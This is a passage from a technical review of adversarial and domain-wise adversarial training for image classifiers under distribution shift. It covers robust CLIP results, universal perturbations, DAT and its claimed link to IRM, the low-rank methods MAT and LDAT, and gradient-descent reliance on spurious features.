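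In the Waterbirds experiment, Moayeri and colleagues used the same published models as Salman and colleagues and also trained a linear layer on frozen features, but they tested the results differently. Salman and colleagues measured accuracy on data like the new training data, and the robust features did better. Moayeri and colleagues measured accuracy separately for birds whose backgrounds broke the training correlation, and in most cases the accuracy gap between these birds and the others was wider with the robust features.

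One experiment by Salman and colleagues tested a shift without fine-tuning. It used Stylized ImageNet, which repaints ImageNet photographs in the styles of various paintings, replacing an object's texture but keeping its outline. Robust models classified these images better than ordinary models did. This result may be consistent with the findings on backgrounds. Texture consists of small local variations that a perturbation can easily disrupt, so adversarial training discourages a model from using it. A background feature such as a lake behind a bird is large and much harder to disrupt.

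### Pretrained vision-language models

CLIP is a model that learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. It can classify a picture "zero-shot", with no training on the classes in question, by finding the class name whose embedding lies closest. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compare ordinary and robust CLIP models on ImageNet and several shifted versions of it. TeCoA and FARE, two of the methods, start from OpenAI's CLIP and fine-tune it adversarially on ImageNet, with L∞ budgets of 2/255 or 4/255. The clean accuracies in per cent were:

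| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, large | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 87.8 | 59.6 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 80.1 | 58.4 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 85.5 | 59.7 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 74.4 | 54.2 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 80.2 | 56.7 |

ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that researchers chose because an earlier network misclassified them. Adversarial fine-tuning at 2/255 lowered accuracy by 30 to 38 points on ImageNet-A and by 16 to 21 points on ObjectNet, but barely changed accuracy on sketches.

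Lower clean accuracy cannot explain these losses, because TeCoA at 2/255 gained 4.6 points on ImageNet and still lost 21.3 on ObjectNet. But TeCoA trains on ImageNet labels, and fine-tuning on one dataset can make a model less general even without perturbations. FARE is the better test because it uses no labels. It trains the network to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. Without perturbations, the original CLIP would already satisfy this objective, so training would change nothing. Training with perturbations therefore caused FARE's loss of 15.5 points on ObjectNet, compared with only one point on ImageNet.

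This supports Moayeri and colleagues' ObjectNet result in a much larger model and with L∞ perturbations, for which their own evidence was weaker. It does not establish that backgrounds are the cause, because robust models also tend to discard fine detail, which may be needed to recognise objects that are small or seen from an odd angle. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain many such objects, whereas sketches consist mostly of outlines. Running the same models on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand would help separate the two explanations.

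Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute the damage from adversarial training to adding robustness late, in a short round of fine-tuning on a small dataset. Their model, ΔCLIP, is trained on adversarial images throughout pretraining on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned images. It scored 74.8% on ImageNet, 46.1% on ImageNet-A, 63.3% on ObjectNet, 91.3% on ImageNet-R and 68.3% on sketches. Under an L∞ attack of 4/255, its ObjectNet accuracy was 42.9%, compared with the 0% they report for an ordinary CLIP.

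These clean scores are far higher than those of the fine-tuned models on ObjectNet, but ΔCLIP is also a larger network with more training data and higher-resolution images. The OpenAI model with the same image resolution scored 77.5% on ImageNet-A and 71.7% on ObjectNet, well above ΔCLIP, but 61.0% on sketches, well below it. Training data alone can produce differences this large. OpenCLIP, an ordinary model of the same size as OpenAI's but trained on a different image dataset, scored 46.5% on ImageNet-A and 59.9% on ObjectNet. The effect of ΔCLIP's adversarial pretraining on its accuracy under natural shift is unknown without an ordinary model trained on the same data for comparison.

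## One perturbation shared by a whole domain

Per-example adversarial training alters each picture separately, but a new domain usually changes many pictures in a similar way. A different camera location, for instance, puts a new background behind every animal. Xin and colleagues therefore applied the same perturbation to every training picture within a domain, hoping it would act on what those pictures have in common. Their method, domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), builds on earlier work on attacks that apply a single perturbation to every image.

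### Universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that adding one faint pattern to almost any photograph can change the label a network gives it. To build the pattern, they went through 10,000 ImageNet pictures one at a time. Whenever the pattern failed to change a picture's label, they added the smallest further change that did, then shrank the result to fit a fixed size limit. With an L∞ limit of 10/255, the pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new pictures, depending on the network.

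On one network, a universal perturbation with about 4% of the L2 norm of a typical image changed 85% of predicted labels, while random noise of the same norm changed only 10%. The network assigned most of the perturbed images to a few classes.

Retraining on a fixed set of such patterns gave little protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images altered using ten precomputed perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the fine-tuned network. The new perturbation still changed 76% of the network's labels, compared with 94% before fine-tuning, and further rounds of fine-tuning did not help.

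### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, instead updated the perturbation continually during training. Their objective is

$$\min_f \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

The only difference from per-example training is that the maximisation is outside the average, so a single $\delta$ has to raise the average loss over all the images. A per-example attacker could choose the same $\delta$ for every image, so at equal budgets the universal attack is never stronger. This is why ordinary adversarial training also defends against universal perturbations, as *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reports, though it loses more clean accuracy than necessary.

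UAT keeps one perturbation $\delta$ throughout training. For each batch, it adds the current $\delta$ to every image and updates the network, then takes one gradient step on $\delta$ to raise the batch's average loss and projects $\delta$ back into the budget. The next batch starts from the updated $\delta$, so small improvements accumulate and UAT needs no inner loop. Training takes about twice as long as ERM. A faster variant computes both updates in the same backward pass and takes almost the same time as ERM.

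The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so a perturbation could raise the average loss by making the model's prediction extremely wrong on a single image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image when they compute universal attacks, so that the perturbation has to work on many images. In their ImageNet tests, the cap made the attack stronger.

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, an ordinary network scored 95.2% on clean images and 9.2% under a universal attack. Networks trained with per-example PGD scored 87.3% and 86.1% respectively, while those trained with UAT scored 93.5% and 91.8%. Training with a shared perturbation therefore reduced clean accuracy much less, but these tests involved no new domain.

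### The DAT algorithm

DAT keeps a separate perturbation $\delta_e$ for each training domain $e$. Training starts from random perturbations and repeats these steps for each domain in turn:

1. Draw a batch of images from the domain, with the usual random crops, flips and colour changes.
2. Compute how the batch's average loss changes with $\delta_e$, and move $\delta_e$ one step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises it.
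3. If $\delta_e$ now exceeds the budget, project it back.
4. Add $\delta_e$ to every image in the batch and clip the results to the valid range of pixel values.
5. Update the network by gradient descent on these images, with their original labels.

The perturbations carry over from one round to the next, and the trained network classifies unperturbed test images. On PACS, which has four domains, DAT learns three perturbations for several thousand training images. Each batch needs two backward passes, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. Xin and colleagues used an L2 budget, and on NICO they also capped the loss of each image, as Shafahi and colleagues had done.

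DAT is the same as UAT when there is a single training domain, and the same as per-example adversarial training when each domain has one image. MAT and LDAT, the methods of Wang and colleagues, lie between these two cases and let the perturbation vary within a domain.

### The size of the average gradient

For small budgets, a linear approximation shows what sharing the perturbation changes. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss on one image by about $\langle\nabla_x\mathcal{L},\delta\rangle$. If every image has its own $\delta$, each one can point along that image's gradient, and under an L2 budget the loss on that image rises by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|$. Per-example training therefore minimises approximately

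$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|\big]$$

If all images in a domain share $\delta_e$, the average rise is $\langle\mathbb{E}_e[\nabla_x\mathcal{L}],\delta_e\rangle$, where $\mathbb{E}_e$ is the average over domain $e$. The best shared perturbation points along the average gradient, so the objective for that domain is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\mathcal{L}] + \varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_e[\nabla_x\mathcal{L}]\big\|$$

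Per-example training penalises the average size of the gradients. DAT averages the gradients first and penalises the size of the result, which is never larger than the average size because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel.

A linear classifier with score $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$ gives the class "cow" the probability $\sigma(f(x))=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to each image is $w$ times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class, with a negative sign for cows and a positive sign for camels.

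Suppose that every residual is 0.5 and that 70% of the domain's pictures show cows. Each gradient has size $0.5\|w\|$, so the per-example penalty is $0.5\|w\|$ (times $\varepsilon$). The average gradient is

$$0.7\times(-0.5w) + 0.3\times(0.5w) = -0.2w$$

so the DAT penalty is only $0.2\|w\|$. If cows and camels are equally common, the per-example penalty stays at $0.5\|w\|$ but the DAT penalty is zero.

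The residuals need not be equal. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability of "cow", and let $t$ be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. The gradient is then $(\hat p-t)\,w$, and the DAT penalty is $\|w\|$ times the gap between the average predicted probability and the true share of cows in the domain. A linear classifier therefore has no penalty if these match in every domain, even if it misclassifies many pictures.

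### A shift in the intercept

The reason is that a shared perturbation can do very little to a linear classifier. The perturbed score is

$$f(x+\delta_e) = \langle w,x\rangle + \big(b + \langle w,\delta_e\rangle\big)$$

A shared perturbation moves every score in the domain by the same amount, at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$, which is equivalent to changing the intercept $b$. If there is only one domain, ERM has already set the intercept so that the average prediction matches the share of cows, so the first-order penalty is zero.

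The remaining effect is second-order. For a classifier that gives every picture a probability of 0.5, with equally many cows and camels, shifting every score by the same 0.1 raises the average loss by only 0.00125. Per-example perturbations that move each score by 0.1 in the harmful direction raise it by 0.05. The penalty from the shared shift grows with $\|w\|^2$, as in ridge regression, so there is no reason to expect it to make the classifier use spurious features less.

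The penalty can be more useful with several domains, because they share one intercept. Suppose half the pictures in each of two domains show cows, but the background is grass in 80% of the first domain's pictures and 20% of the second's, and sand in the rest. A background classifier that gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand predicts 74% cows in the first domain and 26% in the second. Its penalty is $0.24\|w\|$ in each domain, while a classifier that uses the animal's shape has no penalty. Linear DAT can therefore discourage a spurious feature if its frequency differs between domains and the share of each label stays the same.

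Colored MNIST has no such difference. Red and green are about equally common in every domain, as are the two labels, and only the correlation between colour and label changes. A classifier that uses only colour therefore predicts each label in the right proportion in every domain, so its linearised penalty is zero. If DAT reduces reliance on colour there, the effect must come from the network's nonlinearity.

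A single perturbation can fool a deep network on a much larger share of images than it can a linear classifier. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) points out that one vector can fool a linear two-class classifier on only half the images if the classes are balanced, because it pushes every score the same way. The paper attributes the difference to the curvature of the deep network's boundary between classes, which bends towards the images along certain directions that are the same for many images.

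They prove that small universal perturbations exist under this condition, and that random vectors drawn from the shared directions work as such perturbations. DAT could smooth the network along these directions, but the theorem does not show that they correspond to backgrounds or colours. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether DAT removes spurious features.

### Invariant risk minimisation

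Xin and colleagues give another argument for DAT, a mathematical link to IRM. Suppose that 80% of cows stand on grass in one training domain and 90% in another. The best way to turn the background into a prediction then differs between the two domains, but the best way to use the animal's shape can be the same. IRM uses this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $\beta$ on top of it, and require $\beta$ to be optimal in every domain at once:

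$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\;\sum_e R^e(\beta\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\bar\beta}R^e(\bar\beta\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$. Checking the condition exactly would require a separate optimisation for every domain each time $\Phi$ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, instead treats the whole network as the representation and fixes the classifier to multiplication by 1. It then penalises any domain where a different multiplier $c$ would lower the loss:

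$$\min_f\;\sum_e\Big[R^e(f) + \lambda\Big(\frac{d}{dc}R^e(c f)\Big|_{c=1}\Big)^2\Big]$$

In the original Colored MNIST experiment, IRMv1 reached 66.9% in the reversed test domain, compared with 17.1% for ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that invariance across the training domains extends to new domains, but their proof covers only linear models and requires more training domains as the number of input features grows. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 failed on variants of Colored MNIST, so even a close link to IRMv1 would not guarantee that DAT finds invariant features.

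### How close the link to DAT is

For the logistic loss, differentiating with respect to $c$ gives $(\hat p-t)f(x)$ for each image, while differentiating with respect to the image gives $(\hat p-t)\nabla_x f(x)$. The two penalties for a domain are therefore

$$\text{IRMv1:}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[(\hat p-t)\,f(x)\big]\Big)^2 \qquad \text{DAT:}\;\Big\|\mathbb{E}_e\big[(\hat p-t)\,\nabla_x f(x)\big]\Big\|$$

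A network with ReLU activations is linear in a small region around each image, so its score can be written as $f(x)=\langle\nabla_x f(x),x\rangle+B_x$, where $B_x$ collects the effects of the bias terms. Substituting this into the IRMv1 penalty gives

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[(\hat p-t)\,(\langle\nabla_x f(x),x\rangle+B_x)\big]\Big)^2$$

Both penalties average the same gradients, but IRMv1 first multiplies each gradient by the corresponding image, adds a bias term and squares the result. Xin and colleagues call the IRMv1 penalty a reweighted version of the DAT penalty. They state this relationship for any activation function, but their proof assumes a piecewise linear network.

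The two penalties differ by more than a reweighting, because the multiplication turns each image's vector of pixel gradients into one number, which can be positive for one image and negative for another. Terms that cancel in one penalty can therefore add up in the other.

For example, a linear classifier on Colored MNIST could use only colour and give the label suggested by the colour a probability of 0.85. This probability is right for the pooled training data, but too high in the domain where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and too low in the one where it agrees 90% of the time. The scores are ±1.73, so the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is 0.05 × 1.73 ≈ 0.087 in the first domain and −0.087 in the second. Squaring it gives a penalty of about 0.0075 in each domain, which can matter when $\lambda$ is large. The linearised DAT penalty is zero in both domains because the errors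 for red and green digits cancel. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape, and gives the label suggested by the shape a probability of 0.75, has no penalty under either method, so only IRMv1 distinguishes it from the colour classifier.

The link is closest when each domain consists of one image. In a ReLU network without bias terms, perturbing an image $x$ by $\pm\varepsilon x$ multiplies its score by $1\pm\varepsilon$. The squared first-order effect on the loss in such a network is therefore $\varepsilon^2$ times the IRMv1 penalty. But DAT with one image per domain is per-example adversarial training, and $\pm\varepsilon x$ is usually not the most harmful perturbation. Such domains also defeat the purpose of IRM, since a single image cannot show how a correlation varies.

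When domains have many images, the same reasoning links IRMv1 to a different form of adversarial training, in which one brightness factor multiplies every image in the domain. DAT instead adds one fixed pattern to every image. The connection to IRM may have inspired DAT, but IRM's theoretical support does not extend to it.

### Backgrounds and low frequencies

Xin and colleagues also argue that a shared perturbation is especially suited to backgrounds. Pictures taken on grass share large, smooth areas of green, so much of the background has low spatial frequency. The animals have fine detail at high frequencies, and their shape and position vary from picture to picture. A perturbation that must work for the whole domain should therefore match the grass more than the animals, and training against this perturbation should make the network ignore the grass.

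In support, they cite the finding of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that universal perturbations are related to a low-dimensional subspace, and say that this subspace fits the statistics of backgrounds. But the subspace in the original paper contains the directions from natural images to the nearest class boundary, so it describes the network's sensitivities, not the content of the pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried the average ImageNet picture as a perturbation and found it much weaker than the universal one.

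Other work on universal attacks gives no special role to low frequencies either. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, attribute the success of these attacks to networks' high sensitivity to high-frequency content. In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), perturbations confined to middle frequencies fooled networks far more often than those confined to low or high ones. These studies show that sharing a perturbation does not by itself make it smooth, though they attacked networks after training, and perturbations learned during DAT could look different.

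NICO fits the argument imperfectly. Xin and colleagues use its pictures of animals on grass as their example, but in each of the benchmark's training domains, animals and vehicles mostly appear on different backgrounds, so the pictures that share a perturbation do not share a background.

Xin and colleagues tested the idea more directly with ImageNet-9. They trained on 4,185 Mixed-Same pictures and tested on 4,185 Mixed-Rand pictures, which have random backgrounds. DAT scored 72.6% and ERM 71.9%, a difference of about 29 pictures. The scores have no error bars, but sampling of the test pictures alone gives each a standard error of about 0.7 points, as large as the difference. The experiment also has only one training domain, so it tests UAT and cannot show any benefit from separate perturbations for each domain.

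Heatmaps of the image regions that most influence the prediction seem more favourable to DAT. In the NICO pictures shown, DAT's cover the animals more closely than those of ERM or per-example training. But it is impossible to tell from a few chosen pictures how often this happens, and accuracy on NICO barely changed.

### Benchmark results

Xin and colleagues compared DAT with ERM on four datasets, first with several training domains and then with one. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

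| Dataset | ERM, several domains | DAT, several domains | ERM, one domain | DAT, one domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 68.4 ± 2.0 | 45.8 ± 0.7 | 46.0 ± 2.0 |
| NICO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.6 ± 1.7 | 63.2 ± 2.9 | 64.4 ± 0.7 |
| PACS | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 59.8 ± 1.6 | 59.9 ± 2.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 42.7 ± 0.7 | 27.3 ± 4.0 | 28.1 ± 4.0 |

DAT is ahead in every row, but only the gain on Colored MNIST with several domains is large. The gains on NICO and Terra Incognita are well within the error bars. On PACS, DAT leads by 0.5 or 1.4 points, depending on the ERM baseline. Compared with Xin and colleagues' own ERM runs, it gains 4.7 points on sketches and 3.4 on cartoons but loses 2.1 on photographs and 0.5 on art.

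It is also somewhat unclear how the PACS models were selected. According to the description of the experiments, they were selected on the training domains, but the detailed results appear to list the same DAT score under test-domain selection. If the detailed results are right, comparing that score with an ERM score selected on the training domains favours DAT.

A separate DomainBed run covered six datasets, all with training-domain model selection. DAT averaged 71.2% and ERM 70.9%. DAT beat ERM by a point or less on PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, and was slightly behind on VLCS and rotated MNIST digits. CORAL, an older method that matches the means and covariances of features across domains, averaged 71.8%. The baseline scores came from DomainBed's published results.

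Xin and colleagues also found that DAT models trained with larger batches tended to score higher on PACS. They take this as support for domain-wise perturbations, because a larger batch gives a better estimate of the domain's average gradient. But larger batches can also help ordinary training, so separating the two effects would require a similar plot for ERM.

### Colored MNIST depends on model selection

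The gain of 9.9 points on Colored MNIST is the main evidence that DAT helps under correlation shift, and it needs model selection on the test domain. With selection on the training domains, DAT averages 52.1% and ERM 52.0%. The scores for each held-out domain, in per cent, show what selection does:

| Colour agrees with label in held-out domain | ERM, selected on training domains | DAT, selected on training domains | ERM, selected on test domain | DAT, selected on test domain |
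|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 78.5 ± 4.8 |
| 80% | 73.2 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 79.3 ± 0.2 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.2 | 30.0 | 47.5 ± 2.6 |
| Average | 52.0 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 68.4 |

With training-domain selection, DAT scores 10.2% in the reversed domain, so it relies almost completely on colour. Selection on the reversed domain raises the score to 47.5%, a large improvement on ERM's 30.0% and on the 29.0% that UAT reached with the same range of budgets. Separate perturbations therefore do seem to matter here. But 47.5% is still slightly below the score of about 50% that a network would get by giving every digit the same label, so this result does not show that DAT learned to recognise the digits. IRMv1's 66.9% in the original experiment is better evidence that a network learned to do so.

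The gains in the other two domains are harder to explain as invariance. In the domain where colour alone would give 80% accuracy, DAT reaches 79.3%, well above the 75% limit for a classifier that ignores colour. The selected networks must therefore have used colour, even though it agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other, and so does not predict the label in the pooled training data. These two domains account for about two fifths of DAT's total gain over ERM.

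One possible reason is that DAT updates the network on one domain at a time, which may leave it biased towards the domain it saw last. Another is that each domain's perturbation identifies its images, so the network could learn to use colour one way when it detects the first pattern and the opposite way when it detects the second. Test images carry neither pattern, so the network might treat them like either domain, and selection on the test domain would keep the runs in which it treated them like the helpful one. Both explanations are guesses, but the second could be tested by swapping the patterns on networks trained with each domain's perturbation.

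Selecting models on the test domain can help DAT a lot, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for IRM. The search on Colored MNIST varied DAT's perturbation budget from 0.1 to 100, which produced very different models to choose from. ERM has no setting with a comparable effect. Neither DAT nor IRM offers a usable gain on Colored MNIST to someone without labelled data from the new domain.

### One training domain and the ensemble control

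With a single training domain, DAT's gains on the four benchmarks range from 0.1 to 1.2 points, all within the error bars. DAT does somewhat better on digits, where Xin and colleagues trained on MNIST and tested on the four collections that Volpi and colleagues had used for ADA. It averaged 52.1%, compared with 49.3% for an ERM score taken from earlier work. DAT gained about 3 points on MNIST digits with photographic backgrounds, 3.5 on computer-generated digits and 4.4 on handwritten postcodes, but only 0.4 on photographed house numbers. ADA averaged 53.2% after four rounds, compared with a slightly stronger ERM baseline of 50.7%. DAT's gains on digits, like ADA's, are under diversity shift.

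To check whether DAT does more than combine several single-domain models, Xin and colleagues trained a separate UAT model on each training domain and combined the models' predictions by vote. This ensemble scored 58.2% on Colored MNIST and 60.8% on NICO, compared with 68.4% and 72.6% for DAT. A simple vote therefore does not explain DAT's results, but the ensemble is a weak baseline because each of its models trains on only part of the data. On NICO, even ERM falls from 72.1% to 63.2% when trained on one domain. The Colored MNIST comparison also relies on test-domain selection.

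A better control would keep the DAT algorithm and all the training data, but assign the images to domains at random. Each domain would still have its own perturbation, though the domains would no longer differ in their spurious correlations. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from training with several perturbations, and the original domain labels would be unnecessary.

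## Low-rank perturbations

DAT gives each domain its own pattern but does not restrict what the pattern looks like. Wang and colleagues argue that its structure matters too. They expect backgrounds such as grass or snow to have low rank because they consist of recurring parts, so they designed two methods, MAT and LDAT, that train against low-rank perturbations. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. A 224 × 224 grid of numbers has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of the same row, and rank 224 if no row can be built from the others.

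### Two ways to reduce the rank

For one colour channel, the perturbation of each image in a domain can be written as a row of 50,176 numbers, one per pixel. Stacking these rows gives a matrix with one row per image. In per-example training the rows can all be different, so the matrix's rank can be as high as the number of images. MAT is meant to lower this rank by keeping only $k$ perturbations per domain, with $k$ at most 20 in the main experiments.

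LDAT instead limits the rank of a single perturbation, laid out as an $N \times N$ grid like the image itself. It builds the grid as a product of two thin matrices, $A$ with $l$ columns and $B$ with $l$ rows, so the rank cannot exceed $l$. The two objectives are

$$\text{MAT:}\quad \min_f \sum_e \max_{\alpha^e,\,\delta^e} \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\mathcal{L}\Big(f\Big(x+\sum_{i=1}^k \alpha_i^e\delta_i^e\Big),y\Big)\Big],\qquad \|\delta_i^e\|_2\le\varepsilon,\;\; \alpha_i^e\ge 0,\;\; \sum_i\alpha_i^e=1$$

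$$\text{LDAT:}\quad \min_f \sum_e \max_{A^e,\,B^e} \mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+A^eB^e),y)\big],\qquad \|A^eB^e\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

MAT starts from random perturbations and weights, and repeats these steps for each domain in turn:

1. Draw a batch of images and add the current mixture $\sum_i\alpha_i\delta_i$ to every one of them.
2. Move each $\delta_i$ a step in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, and do the same for each weight $\alpha_i$ with a smaller step size.
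3. Project each $\delta_i$ back into the budget.
4. Add the new mixture to the same images and update the network.

LDAT follows the same steps, but updates $A$ and $B$ and then scales their product down if it exceeds the budget. Like DAT, both methods need two backward passes per batch.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, the methods store very different amounts of data per domain:

| Method | Numbers stored per domain |
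|---|---|
| Per-example, 2,500 images | 376,320,000 |
| MAT, $k$ = 20 | 3,010,580 |
| DAT | 150,528 |
| LDAT, $l$ = 20 | 26,880 |

The first row shows how many numbers would be needed to store every perturbation at once, although per-example training normally recomputes them for each batch. Compared with DAT, LDAT stores under a fifth as many numbers and MAT stores 20 times as many. Wang and colleagues recommend LDAT when memory is limited and found no significant difference in training time.

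### What the mixture in MAT adds

MAT adds the same mixture to every image in the domain, so all the rows in the stacked matrix are identical and its rank is 1 for any $k$, as in DAT. Wang and colleagues, however, describe MAT as a low-rank version of per-example training, which would place it between that method and DAT.

The mixture does not enlarge the set of possible perturbations either. If $k$ perturbations each fit an L2 budget, so does their weighted average, and MAT can produce any permitted perturbation by setting all $k$ equal to it. The inner maximum is therefore the same as in DAT with the same budget, and both methods would train the same network if they solved the inner problem perfectly.

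Any difference must come from how the search for the perturbation proceeds. Let $g$ be the gradient of the average loss with respect to the mixture. The gradient with respect to $\delta_i$ is $\alpha_i g$, so a step of size $\gamma$ on every $\delta_i$ moves the mixture by

$$\gamma\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i^2\Big)g$$

With 20 equal weights, this is one twentieth of DAT's step. The mixture also starts out smaller, because twenty random perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ point in nearly perpendicular directions and their average has a length of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{20}$, or 22% of the budget. MAT therefore resembles DAT with a smaller step size and a weaker perturbation early in training, until the $\delta_i$ line up. Learning the weights changes this somewhat by favouring perturbations that already point along $g$.

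The published algorithm also makes the weights sum to 1 only at the start. Step 2 changes the weights and no later step restores their sum, so the mixture could exceed the budget unless the code corrects the sum.

Wang and colleagues say that MAT can describe more complex backgrounds than LDAT because it has a higher rank. MAT's mixture can indeed have any rank up to 224 when viewed as a grid, but so can DAT's perturbation. A method that gave each image its own mixture of $k$ shared perturbations would lie between DAT and per-example training, and its stacked matrix would have a rank of up to $k$.

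### What low rank means in an image

LDAT does restrict the perturbation. For a small budget, the effect follows from the linear approximation used for DAT, where the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the length of the average gradient. Lay out the average gradient of channel $c$ as a grid, and let $\sigma_{c,1}\ge\sigma_{c,2}\ge\dots$ be its singular values, the strengths of the rank-1 patterns that add up to the grid. The best perturbation of rank $l$ keeps only the $l$ strongest patterns in each channel, so the penalty is

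$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_{i=1}^{l}\sigma_{c,i}^2}$$

The DAT penalty has the same form but includes all the patterns, so the LDAT penalty is never larger. With $l$ = 20, LDAT would keep 30% of the DAT penalty if all 224 patterns were equally strong, and nearly all of it if a few patterns dominated.

However, low rank is a poor description of a background. An even tint has rank 1, as does a picture with bright sky above a straight horizon and dark grass below. But a single bright rectangle also has rank 1, and it could cover the animal instead of the background. The finest possible checkerboard has rank 1 too, although it consists entirely of high-frequency detail, while a thin diagonal line from corner to corner has full rank. Repetition lowers the rank only if it lines up with the rows and columns of the image, and blades of grass do not line up this way. Wang and colleagues do not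 measure the rank of any real background or animal, so the premise that low rank separates the two remains untested.

### Why ERM uses a background it does not need

Wang and colleagues also support MAT and LDAT with a theorem. It modifies a result about ERM from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), which asks why ERM relies on backgrounds even when the animal's shape is enough to classify every picture. In Wang and Wang's separability model, the background helps because the core feature is noisy, but that explanation doesn't apply when the core feature is perfect.

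Their simplest example has one core feature, $x_c = y$, where $y$ is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The spurious feature $x_s$ equals $\beta y$ in a fraction $p$ of the examples and $-\beta y$ in the rest, where $\beta$ is the spurious feature's size. The data therefore consist of four points: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The classifier's score is $w_cx_c + w_sx_s$.

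The max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, ignores the spurious feature here for every $p$ below 1. Gradient descent approaches this classifier in the long run, but very slowly. For $\beta$ = 1 and the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training process exactly. The margin is $w_c+w_s$ on examples with the usual background and $w_c-w_s$ on the others. Starting from zero weights and using very small steps, these margins grow as

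$$w_c+w_s=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_c-w_s=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The ratio $w_s/w_c$ then measures reliance on the spurious feature:

| Training time $t$ | $p$ = 0.6 | $p$ = 0.9 | $p$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

At $p$ = 0.9, reducing the ratio to 0.05 takes a training time of about 6 billion. When all the weights are near zero, every example has about the same loss, and the steps follow the average of $yx_s$, which is $(2p-1)\beta$, so gradient descent picks up the spurious correlation at the start. The gradients then shrink as the classifier fits the data, so the ratio falls extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the effect of a statistical skew.

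The ratio measures how much the classifier relies on the spurious feature, not its error. In this example the ratio stays below 1, so the classifier would still label every point correctly if the correlation reversed. At $p$ = 0.9 and $t$ = 100, it would make a mistake only if the spurious feature were also almost four times as large at test time as in training.

Their general theorem covers core features with many dimensions, provided that they determine the label, have the same distribution in every domain and are independent of the spurious feature within each class. It also assumes that the core features are distributed in the same way among examples with the usual background and those with the unusual one. After long enough training, the ratio $R=\beta w_s/|\langle w_c,x_c\rangle|$ satisfies

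$$\Omega\left(\frac{\ln(c+p)-\ln\big(c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)}{M\,\ln(1+t)}\right)\;\le\;R\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1+t)}\right),\qquad c=\frac{2(2M-1)}{\beta^2}$$

$M$ is the largest margin of the max-margin classifier on any training example, and $\Omega$ and $\mathcal{O}$ mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors. Both bounds are zero when $p$ = 0.5 and rise with $p$. The ratio lies between them, so reliance grows with the correlation.

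Nagarajan and colleagues tested statistical skew in neural networks. They made two copies of every image, one with the usual spurious feature and one with the opposite, then repeated the usual copies until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. The repetition adds no new images, so it does not change which classifiers can separate the data. Networks trained on the repeated set still relied more on the spurious feature, both for digits with an extra on-or-off channel and for CIFAR-10 pictures with a coloured line.

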